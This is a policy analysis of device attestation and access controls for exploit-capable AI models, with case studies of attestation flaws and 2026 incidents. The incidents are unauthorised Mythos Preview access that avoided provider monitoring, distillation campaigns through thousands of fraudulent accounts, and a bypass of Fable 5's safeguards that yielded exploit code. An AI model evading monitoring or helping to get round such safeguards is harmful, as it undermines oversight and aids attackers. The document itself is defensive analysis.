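These figures are consistent because they measure different things. The lag of 3.4 months comes from a single score for all-round ability, so strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another. The lag of six to seven months covers only cybersecurity skill and concerns a different model. Epoch AI estimated in May that the lag in general ability had averaged four months since January, which is close to the figure from the Artificial Analysis scores. The cybersecurity figure is the right one for a rule about access to exploit-writing models.

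The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months where the test data were public, but eight to ten months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can train their models on public test questions, even by accident, so public tests may understate the lag.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports the institute's own cybersecurity tests. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. The institute had measured a lag of six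 to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. A full attempt at the simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed model it matched.

An open model is also less likely to refuse harmful requests. The safety non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, so it may be more useful to a moderately ambitious criminal than a stolen ChatGPT account with the ordinary safeguards on.

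Still, being "a few months behind" can mean a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving fast. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cybersecurity at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had recorded, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its July results could not be used to predict whether open models would match those jumps.

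### What a lead of six months is worth

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everybody has a model that can exploit them. They need to know both how long the gap is and how quickly people install updates.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A thousand organisations run the same program, and a new closed model can find a serious flaw in it. Defenders with access to the model take one month to find the flaw and release an update. After that, half of the organisations that are still vulnerable install the update in every period of *h* months. If an equally capable open model appears *L* months after the closed one, the number still vulnerable on that day is

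1,000 × 2^(−(*L* − 1)/*h*)

| Time for half of the remaining organisations to update | Still vulnerable after a six-month lead | Still vulnerable after a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 1 | 63 |
| One month | 31 | 250 |
| Two and a half months | 250 | 574 |
| Five months | 500 | 758 |
| Ten months | 707 | 871 |

If organisations update quickly, a six-month lead leaves few of them vulnerable when the open model arrives, but if they update very slowly, most are still vulnerable. The three extra months protect the most organisations in the middle row, 324 of them, because the fastest have nearly finished updating by month three and the slowest have barely started. Real organisations update in a less orderly way than this, and some equipment never gets an update.

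The calculation also assumes that attackers cannot use the closed model in the meantime. If a thief gets into an approved account during the first month, all 1,000 organisations are still exposed to him, however long the official lead is. The strongest answer to the charge of futility is that the lead helps only if access to the closed model is secure while the lead lasts.

But attackers may not have to wait for an equally capable model. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows where the flaw is, which can make the flaw easier to exploit than one an attacker has to find unaided. In the illustration, an attacker could start this way in month one, with all 1,000 organisations still vulnerable. Getting the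 update to users sooner would help protect those organisations, but guarding the closed model more tightly would not.

Futility is therefore a good argument against keeping a strict device rule on an old model. Once people can download an equally capable model, the rule no longer keeps the capability from anybody, though customers may still want it to protect their own files. Futility is a weaker argument against a rule for the newest model while that model is still ahead of open ones and defenders are using the lead. A provider could set a device rule to lapse when independent tests show that an open model has caught up.

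### Judging the request instead of the machine

Palmer advised the Chrome team to assume that any visitor's device might be "perfectly 'legitimate' but 'malicious'". Byers made a similar point with a picture of a bot controlling the screen, keyboard and mouse of a fully attested computer. If a genuine machine can send harmful requests, a provider might do better to examine the requests.

A provider can look for misuse in several ways that don't depend on whether the user runs Windows, Linux or GrapheneOS. A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that estimates whether a request or an answer belongs to a forbidden category, so that the provider can block it. The provider can also search records of past conversations for a harmful project that somebody has split into harmless-looking pieces. It can compare an account's current activity with its usual activity, and a person can review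 the odd cases and close the account.

Anthropic uses these methods alongside its device rules. It bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. It also generally requires members to let it retain their data so it can monitor for misuse, and it warns approved customers that classifiers may still block work they are allowed to do.

Those mistakes happen because a penetration tester and a criminal may need the same exploit for the same program and may ask for it in the same words. They differ in whether the target's owner has agreed, which the provider can't tell from the request. Access tiers exist largely for this reason. Classifiers block less in the higher tiers, so the provider relies more on knowing who is asking.

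Keeping records has a drawback for the researcher too, because her conversations may describe unfixed flaws. Some customers would rather let a provider inspect their laptops than let it store such details. Anthropic lets organisations with an exemption use the programme internally without data retention, and it plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. A provider that retains nothing can't search a month of requests for patterns, so it has more reason to be strict about sign-in and devices.

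AISI notes that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require some control over access, so none of them can be relied on once a model's weights are public. A ban, for example, does little to stop someone who can open another account the same afternoon.

Provider-side safeguards could plausibly replace some device checks, especially detailed inspection of a laptop's software, but they are a poor substitute for a hardware key. Suppose malware takes over the researcher's session, and her account, normally used to test online shops, starts asking how to attack a water-treatment plant. Her key and her laptop's start-up record would both look fine, but monitoring might catch the change. Monitoring may find nothing unusual if a thief steals her password and asks for the same kind of exploits she does, but requiring the key would keep him out. Anthropic's description of its programme gives no figures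 for how much misuse its classifiers catch, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection its device rules add.

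## How well attestation has withstood attack

A rule based on device evidence is only useful if attackers cannot forge the evidence. Researchers and criminals have found ways to forge it for security keys, PCs, phones and servers. In most cases, a secret leaked from a chip or a manufacturer's files, or a programming mistake let someone get a genuine signature on a false statement. Attackers rarely broke the mathematics of the signatures.

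The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices share it. An attacker who extracts the private key from one laptop can imitate that laptop. If a provider sees the laptop signing in from six cities, it can block that key without affecting other devices. When a manufacturer has put the same key in thousands of devices, an attacker who gets it can imitate any number of them, and a verifier cannot tell the fakes from the real ones. The remedy is to stop trusting the key, which also shuts out the honest owners of every device that shares it.

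### Security keys

In 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that he could copy the private key out of a YubiKey 5, one of the most widely used security keys, after a few minutes with the device. His attack, EUCLEAK, exploited a flaw in a software library from Infineon, which makes the secure chips inside many such products. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest level, so certification is weaker evidence of security than it sounds.

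EUCLEAK barely weakens the researcher's protection against phishing. A criminal in another country cannot use it, because the attack requires physical possession of her key, expensive equipment, technical skill and, in some cases, her PIN or password. NinjaLab says signing in with an affected key is still safer than signing in without one.

The effect on attestation is more serious. Yubico acknowledges in *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) that an attacker could recover the attestation key from an affected device and use it to create a fraudulent YubiKey that passes as genuine. The attacker could buy the device instead of stealing one. The fake would pass OpenAI's check at registration, and its owner could then copy the sign-in credential and share it.

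Roche told Yubico about the flaw in April 2024. A month later the company began shipping keys that used its own library in place of Infineon's. Keys with the older firmware will always have the flaw, because Yubico does not allow firmware updates, which it says can introduce new vulnerabilities. Yubico rated the risk as moderate and offered no replacement programme. The two models that OpenAI says it rejects are both from TrustKey, so Daybreak members can presumably still register an older YubiKey.

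### TPMs and secure start-up

An earlier flaw in Infineon's software affected far more devices and did not require an attacker to touch them. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that someone could calculate the private half of certain RSA keys from the public half alone. RSA and elliptic curves are the bases of the two main types of public-key signature in use. The flaw affected certified chips made since at least 2012. The researchers estimated that the computing for a common 2,048-bit key would cost between $20,000 and $40,000. An attacker who spent that much to get the attestation key from a laptop's TPM could sign start-up records as that laptop from anywhere.

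The researchers confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the total at no fewer than a billion chips, including TPMs in computers from Lenovo, HP, Toshiba and Fujitsu. Infineon had eight months' notice before the researchers went public in October 2017, and by then the major computer makers had released updates. Security keys that followed FIDO's U2F standard were not vulnerable because they used elliptic-curve signatures, the type that EUCLEAK later affected.

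The TPM reference code, which the Trusted Computing Group publishes and manufacturers can build into their products, has also had a serious flaw. In August 2026, CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026) disclosed two vulnerabilities that Intel researchers had reported. Someone with high-level privileges on a computer could obtain a credential for a false TPM key and then use that key to sign made-up attestations. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Improper Object Slot Reuse* (2026), the flaw that allowed this was in every revision of the code up to and including one from 2025.

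Of the 37 companies and projects that CERT/CC listed, AMD and Intel were affected, four were not, and the status of the other 31, including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Microsoft, was unknown. Owners cannot always fix such a flaw quickly. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* shows that the company sent repaired firmware to PC makers between May and August 2026, one processor family at a time. Each PC maker then had to turn the firmware into an update for its own models, which owners had to install.

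Organisations that issue credentials to TPMs could act before the flaw is fixed on each computer. The Trusted Computing Group's advisory describes a check that detects a false key before the issuer certifies it. An AI provider that ran its own verifier could therefore protect itself from new false keys without waiting for its customers to update, though it might have to reissue credentials it had already given out.

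Leaked keys have weakened Secure Boot, which should block unauthorised start-up software. Binarly's *PKFail* (2024) reports that hundreds of products used a test key from the firmware company AMI as their master key for Secure Boot, and that the private half of one such key had leaked, putting millions of devices at risk. Matrosov and Pagani's *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025) says the problem affected about 10 per cent of firmware. Manufacturers shipped the key even though AMI had labelled it "DO NOT TRUST". TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive* reports that a later check of firmware submitted by the public found untrusted keys in 791 releases, including some for voting machines, medical devices and cash machines.

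On an affected laptop, Secure Boot could be on and still let an attacker's software run. A verifier that checked only whether Secure Boot was on would miss this. One that compared the full start-up record with known-good values would be more likely to detect it, because the TPM still records the hash of the software that loads.

Manufacturers largely repaired PKfail. CERT/CC directed owners to firmware updates and to a tool from Microsoft and its partners that replaces the master key. Matrosov and Pagani saw the share of affected devices fall sharply after the disclosure, and by May 2025 they had found none among that year's new releases.

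Leaked keys for Intel's Boot Guard have been harder to deal with. Boot Guard checks the firmware itself, before Secure Boot runs. A 2022 leak of firmware code exposed private keys affecting 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, and a 2023 ransomware attack on the computer maker MSI exposed Boot Guard keys for 116 more. The manufacturer burns a fingerprint of the key information into the hardware, where it is hard to change, so some firmware released in 2025 still relied on leaked keys. This is worse for attestation than PKfail because the firmware takes some of the earliest measurements, so an attacker who can replace it may be able to give the TPM a false record from the start.

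### Phones

Android phone makers must install a batch attestation key from Google at the factory, and many phones can share the same key. Google (2019) said it might have to revoke such a key because of accidental disclosure, mishandling or suspected theft, and that it must then do so immediately to protect users.

According to A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, the attestation keys come in files called keyboxes, and some have leaked because a manufacturer or supplier left them unprotected. Anyone with a copy can make another device's attestations look valid until Google revokes the key. Google forbids unprotected keyboxes in phones on sale, but it cannot fully automate the check and relies partly on audits and on manufacturers declaring that they comply, so the reliability of a phone's cryptographic proof depends partly on those declarations.

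Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that leaked keys in circulation in August 2026 were still passing Google's Play Integrity checks and helping criminals defeat online identity checks. Licel sells a service that detects these keys, so it has a reason to make the problem sound urgent. It says it spots misused keys two months early on average, apparently meaning before Google revokes them. If that is roughly right, a stolen key works long enough to get through an AI company's sign-up process.

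Newer Android phones get their keys over the network, which reduces the damage from a leaked key, but older phones still use the keys installed at the factory. A provider that accepts factory keys also accepts any leaked ones that Google hasn't detected, but refusing them would turn away people with older phones.

GrapheneOS recommends pinning, in which an app stores a particular phone's key and later asks that phone for a fresh signature. If the researcher had registered her phone this way, a criminal with a leaked batch key could make his device look like a genuine phone but not like hers. Pinning doesn't help at the first registration, when the provider has nothing to compare her phone with.

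### Trusted execution environments in servers

The protected environments in server processors have fared badly against attack over the past two years. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the memory of current servers that disproves a vendor's claim, repeated by RAND, that these environments are "tamper-proof against physical access". Using equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With such a key, an ordinary program can produce false evidence that it is running inside a protected environment. According to SecurityWeek, the attack also works against AMD's version of the technology, and the stolen keys can undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

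AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix, because the company does not think the product should have to withstand physical attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gave the same answer to a different group of researchers, who had also attacked a server's memory by getting access to its motherboard.

Other attacks need only software. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that whoever controls an AMD server's host software and firmware can read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. A cloud company has that control, and the technology is meant to protect customers from it. The researchers told AMD in August 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack succeeded every time,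 and AMD has issued patches for three generations of processors. *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026), in January, described another flaw, in five generations of AMD processors, that could let attackers take control of protected virtual machines. AMD released updates for that flaw too.

An update helps only if a verifier can tell which servers have installed it. AMD designed its signing keys for this purpose, as Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain. Each chip contains a secret root seed. In simplified form, the chip uses it to calculate one value for each possible firmware version *v*, from 255 downwards:

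*s*₂₅₅ = root seed

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = hash(*s*ᵥ)

Version 7 firmware receives *s*₇ and derives its signing key from it. The firmware can hash *s*₇ to get the values for older versions, but it cannot reverse the hash to get *s*₈. If someone finds a flaw in version 7, AMD can release version 8, and verifiers can require a version 8 signature, which an attacker who has broken version 7 cannot produce.

Shen and Qin needed no physical access to extract the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors to use this system. Anyone with a chip's root seed can calculate its signing keys for all firmware versions, including ones AMD hasn't released, so requiring the latest firmware does not stop such an attacker.

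AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that the first step of the attack does not work on firmware from 2021 onwards. When the researchers reported the second step, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action, because the second step depended on the first. This should reassure customers whose server operator keeps the firmware up to date. But Shen and Qin assume an operator who can reinstall the old firmware, and confidential computing is supposed to protect customers from such an operator.

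Each chip has a different seed, so the attacker has to extract each one separately. This limits the damage only if the verifier requires evidence from a particular chip. If it accepts any genuine Milan processor, one compromised chip can supply false evidence for many unprotected servers. The verifier could require evidence from specific chips, check whether one chip's identity appears too often, or stop accepting Milan processors.

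### Revoking keys without shutting out honest users

To revoke a key, the issuer puts its certificate on a public list, and verifiers refuse anything that depends on that certificate. This works only if the list is complete and verifiers check it. Secure Boot has a similar list of start-up programs that computers should no longer accept. Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body for PC firmware, lacked some entries that Microsoft's copy had. Manufacturers using the Forum's copy left their customers open to a publicly known bypass for more than six months.

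A complete list creates a different problem, because revocation also affects owners who did nothing wrong. XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13* points out that when a phone's factory key leaks and Google revokes it, the owner loses services such as digital car keys and may have no way to repair the phone. Owners of older YubiKeys would likewise have to buy new ones if a provider stopped accepting the affected models.

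Estonia faced this problem on a national scale in 2017, when ROCA affected about 800,000 of its identity cards. Estonians used the cards for nearly 5,000 public and private services. After the government suspended the certificates, cardholders had to renew them before they could vote, bank or use prescriptions online, according to SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability*. The Estonian Information System Authority credits the smooth recovery partly to suspending the certificates rather than revoking them outright, as other countries did. Estonia had also built a way to renew certificates from any computer with an internet connection and a card reader. The Authority learned of the flaw from the researchers, after the official notification systems and the vendors failed to warn it.

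An AI company would find revocation easier than a government or a phone maker does. Anthropic's upper two tiers have at most 100 approved users between them. If a model of hardware key turned out to be unsafe, the company could suspend the affected accounts and post replacements the same day, without waiting for the manufacturer to revoke anything. OpenAI's programme for individuals is open to far more people, so a sudden ban on a popular key would be harder to manage. Allowing users a month to replace the key would leave attackers able to exploit it during that time.

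### When the owner is the adversary

Yubico's advice about EUCLEAK was to keep hold of the key and remove it from every account promptly if it goes missing. This is good advice when the owner is the person who needs protecting, but it does nothing about an owner who got approval in order to sell or share access. That owner already has the key and the PIN, and can attack the device for as long as he likes.

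Many designs don't account for a dishonest owner, because their makers assume that the owner and the service are on the same side and that the attacker is somebody else. The table shows the extent to which a dishonest owner would already have what each attack requires.

| Failure | What the attacker needs | Does a dishonest owner have it? |
|---|---|---|
| EUCLEAK, security keys | The key, sometimes a PIN or password, and costly equipment | Everything except the equipment |
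| ROCA, TPMs | A public key and up to $40,000 of computing | No special advantage |
| 2026 flaws in TPM code | High-level privileges on the computer | Yes on a personal computer, perhaps not on one an employer manages |
| TEE.fail, servers | Physical access and under $1,000 of equipment | Yes, if the server is on the owner's premises |
| Fabricked, AMD servers | Control of the host software and firmware | Yes, and so does a cloud company |
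| Root seed theft, EPYC Milan servers | Control of the host software and firmware | Yes, and so does a cloud company |

Managed laptops do better than personal ones in this comparison. If the researcher's employer keeps the administrator rights, she cannot easily forge a start-up record. The employer has little reason to forge one, though the provider still has to trust the employer.

Schemes that release model weights to a customer's own servers are in the weakest position. OPAQUE's standard aims to protect the model from the customer, but a customer who keeps the server on its own premises can open the case. AMD says its technology does not cover this kind of physical access. The weights of a very capable model would be worth far more than $1,000, so a builder should not count on attestation alone to keep them from a determined customer. Running the model in a third company's data centre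 would help because the customer could not touch the machine, but the builder would have to trust that company's staff.

### What capable AI changes

The attacks so far took skilled people a long time. Shen and Qin, for instance, started from old AMD security bulletins that gave hardly any technical detail, and had to work out the flaw by studying the firmware. AI models are getting better at related work, as Mythos's discovery in OpenBSD and GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show.

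Flaws in approved kernels and browsers weaken a device rule even if nobody forges an attestation. A start-up record misses attacks that come later, so it becomes less useful as attackers find more of these flaws. It can still help show whether a laptop has recent updates.

Models may also find flaws in attestation code that people have missed. The flaw in the TPM reference code was present in every revision, and human evaluators missed the one in Infineon's library about 80 times. Manufacturers can use the same models to search their code before they sell it, which could make future devices much safer than current ones.

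Devices already in use are a harder problem. In an open letter in August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories predicted more numerous and more complicated AI-enabled attacks, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The signatories urged defenders to use the present "defenders' window" to fix old weaknesses. A browser can update itself overnight, but a flaw in a security key that accepts no updates, or in start-up code in a processor's read-only memory, stays until somebody replaces the hardware.

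Models have begun to weaken cryptographic algorithms too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a new signature scheme, and found a better attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. Neither result affected any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK result is easy to confirm because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers keys. The AES result takes experts much more effort to check.

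On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US post-quantum standards were not affected. According to Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048.

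It is therefore unknown whether the statement affects attestation. Security keys use elliptic-curve signatures by default, and so do Android's newest root key and the AMD processors that Shen and Qin studied. Attestation from all of these devices is in danger if the weaknesses allow someone to forge those signatures, but it may be unaffected if they concern something else, such as a way of encrypting messages. A provider has good reason to find out now which of its customers' devices could change algorithms, but the statement gives it no grounds to reject any particular device.

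### Which devices can move to post-quantum signatures

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate private keys from public ones, for both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. This would expose the keys of almost every device, as ROCA did for devices with Infineon's library. Post-quantum signatures rely on mathematical problems that should be hard even for such a machine. To adopt them for attestation, a manufacturer has to give each device a new kind of key and certify it, and verifiers have to support the new signatures. The signatures are also large, and a small chip may not have room for them. The smallest in ML-DSA, one of the US post-quantum standards, is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature.

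Existing YubiKeys cannot make the change because Yubico does not update their firmware, and the same is true of any other security key that takes no updates. Owners will need new keys, which is inconvenient but affordable, and a provider can let members register a new key before it stops accepting the old one.

PCs whose TPM runs as firmware inside the main processor have better prospects. AMD repaired the 2026 flaws with new TPM firmware, and could in principle deliver a new signature algorithm and new certificates the same way. Separate TPM chips can get such an update only if their makers offer one and it fits on the chip. Computers that no longer get firmware updates will stay as they are.

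Google can deliver attestation keys to Android phones over the network, which lets it replace a phone's certificates without recalling the phone. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?* reports that since April 10, 2026, phones that get their keys this way have relied only on a new root key. That key uses the elliptic curve P-384, which is not post-quantum. To move to a post-quantum algorithm, Google will have to change the root again, and every service that checks Android attestations will have to add the new one. The secure hardware in each phone will also need software that can produce the new signatures.

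AMD's server processors derive their signing keys from the root seed by hashing, which quantum computers threaten much less, so an update could plausibly use the same seed to produce a post-quantum key. But the first code to run on the chip, which checks whether the next piece of firmware is genuine, is in read-only memory and can't be updated. If that check relies on a signature that attackers learn to forge, they can load their own firmware. Any device with an older signature check fixed in its hardware has this problem.

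New hardware could repeat the mistake if its makers commit to a single new algorithm. An AI model weakened HAWK, a post-quantum algorithm, before anyone had put it into production. The Estonian Information System Authority says Estonia would have suffered far more from ROCA if its identity cards had not carried several cryptographic libraries. When one failed, the cards could use another.

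## Whether a genuine device means a legitimate user

Even if it could not be forged, attestation would only give a provider information about the device. The provider would still have to work out who was using the device and for what. Three events at Anthropic in 2026 show why this matters. Outsiders reportedly gained access to a restricted model, resellers opened thousands of fraudulent accounts, and the US government ordered the company to bar some users because of their nationality.

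We can only infer what a hardware key, a managed device or full attestation of a laptop's software would have changed in each case, because the published accounts leave out many technical details and nobody can rerun the events under different rules.

### Mythos Preview on launch day

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and limited access to the partners in Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter.

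The group supported its story with screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). It used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It found the model partly by using details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named others. The members said they were curious about unreleased models. They had avoided offensive cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to avoid Anthropic's notice. Bloomberg's source claimed that they could reach other unreleased models.

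Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on April 23, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access.

A hardware key would have stopped people who had only copied a password. But the contractor's employee seems to have belonged to the group, and could have touched the key whenever a friend wanted to sign in. For a handful of people, this would have been only a minor nuisance. If the credential was an API key, a rule about sign-in would not have made a difference.

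A managed-device rule would probably have helped the most. If the contractor's systems had accepted only laptops that the contractor managed, the other members' home computers would have failed the check. The employee could still have typed in the others' prompts or let them control the laptop remotely, but everything would have gone through that employee's laptop, where management software might have recorded it. Full attestation would have added little, since no account of the incident mentions tampering with a laptop's software.

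Any of these rules would have had to apply inside the contractor's environment. The Next Web says the unauthorized users exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls, so they might never have encountered a stricter sign-in page at Anthropic. In IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), the security adviser Summer Fowler recommends keeping vendors' systems tightly separated, giving vendors short-lived credentials, and logging which model each person used and why.

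The guessed address suggests a more basic mistake. If the employee had no permission to use Mythos Preview, some server accepted valid credentials without checking whether they covered that model. Checking every request against a list of who may use which model would fix this. Anthropic decides what a contractor is authorised to do and can store that decision on its own servers, but measuring the contractor's laptop would not reveal it.

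David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A device rule reduces the number of computers from which a model can leak, but not the number of people with access.

### Accounts by the thousand

Two months earlier, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic had accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude to improve their own models. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said the three had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. It counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million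 to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers. The resellers spread their traffic over many accounts on Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, and opened a new account whenever Anthropic banned one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

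Anthropic said it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The MiniMax campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

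None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. TechInformed also cited sceptics. Erik Cambria, a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said the line between legitimate use and exploitation "is often blurry". Austin Horng-En Wang of RAND suggested that one motive for going public might be to strengthen the case against selling advanced chips to Chinese companies.

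A later accusation came in July, when the Trump administration said that Moonshot had illegally used Anthropic's technology to build its flagship model. In the first official reply, China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

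The number of accusations has grown. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* describes a campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, three US agencies issued an advisory on September 8 accusing six Chinese companies, including all four named so far. By October, Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven laboratories, though EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to China's AI industry.

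The Alibaba figures average about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many. Some accounts may have sent far more, but with an average this low, a provider that examines accounts one at a time could miss a campaign of this size.

Hardware keys would have made the February campaigns slightly more expensive. At the discounted price OpenAI's users pay for keys bought in pairs, 24,000 keys would cost $816,000, or about five cents per exchange. The resellers would have needed far fewer, because one security key can register with many accounts without the provider recognising that it is the same key. Somebody would have had to touch a key to open each account, but an API key would then have worked unattended.

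A managed-device rule would have changed little unless the provider had also looked into the company enrolling the devices. A reseller can set up a company, enrol some cheap computers in its own management service, and truthfully report that it manages them.

Full attestation might have raised the resellers' costs more if it had identified individual machines. A provider that allowed two accounts per computer would have forced the resellers to find 12,000 computers. This could work for a consumer app, though it would reduce users' privacy somewhat. It would work poorly for the API, because legitimate customers run their programs on rented servers, which a reseller can rent too. A genuine machine can also relay requests from somebody else, as Apple warns about its own attestation service.

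Individual requests can look harmless. Anthropic published an example prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which an ordinary customer might well write. Its purpose became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A device check on any one of those accounts would have missed the pattern.

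Anthropic responded by building tools to detect such patterns and by tightening verification for the types of account that fraudsters had exploited most: education, security research and startups. So people were already abusing the security-research route before the present access tiers existed. According to ExecutiveGov, the September advisory similarly recommends that AI companies watch for unusual accounts and for usage out of proportion to the subscription, share information with one another, and make their answers to suspected distillers less useful for training.

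A reseller can pass an identity check in its own name and then sell access to someone who couldn't pass one. ASIS International reports that a congressional committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries after American laboratories tightened their controls.

### The order to exclude foreign nationals

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. On June 12, Anthropic received a government directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's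 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers of Mythos Preview, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept their access, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost it.

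The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, and that a narrow bypass was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. More than 100 security experts and leaders asked the government to lift the order. They argued that the Mythos models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

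On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic did not mention any new way of checking nationality in its account of restoring access.

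A hardware key alone would not have let Anthropic keep the models on, because it works the same way for a user of any nationality. But if Anthropic had already checked a user's passport to answer the government's question about nationality, and had tied the account to her key, each later sign-in would have been good evidence that the same person was present.

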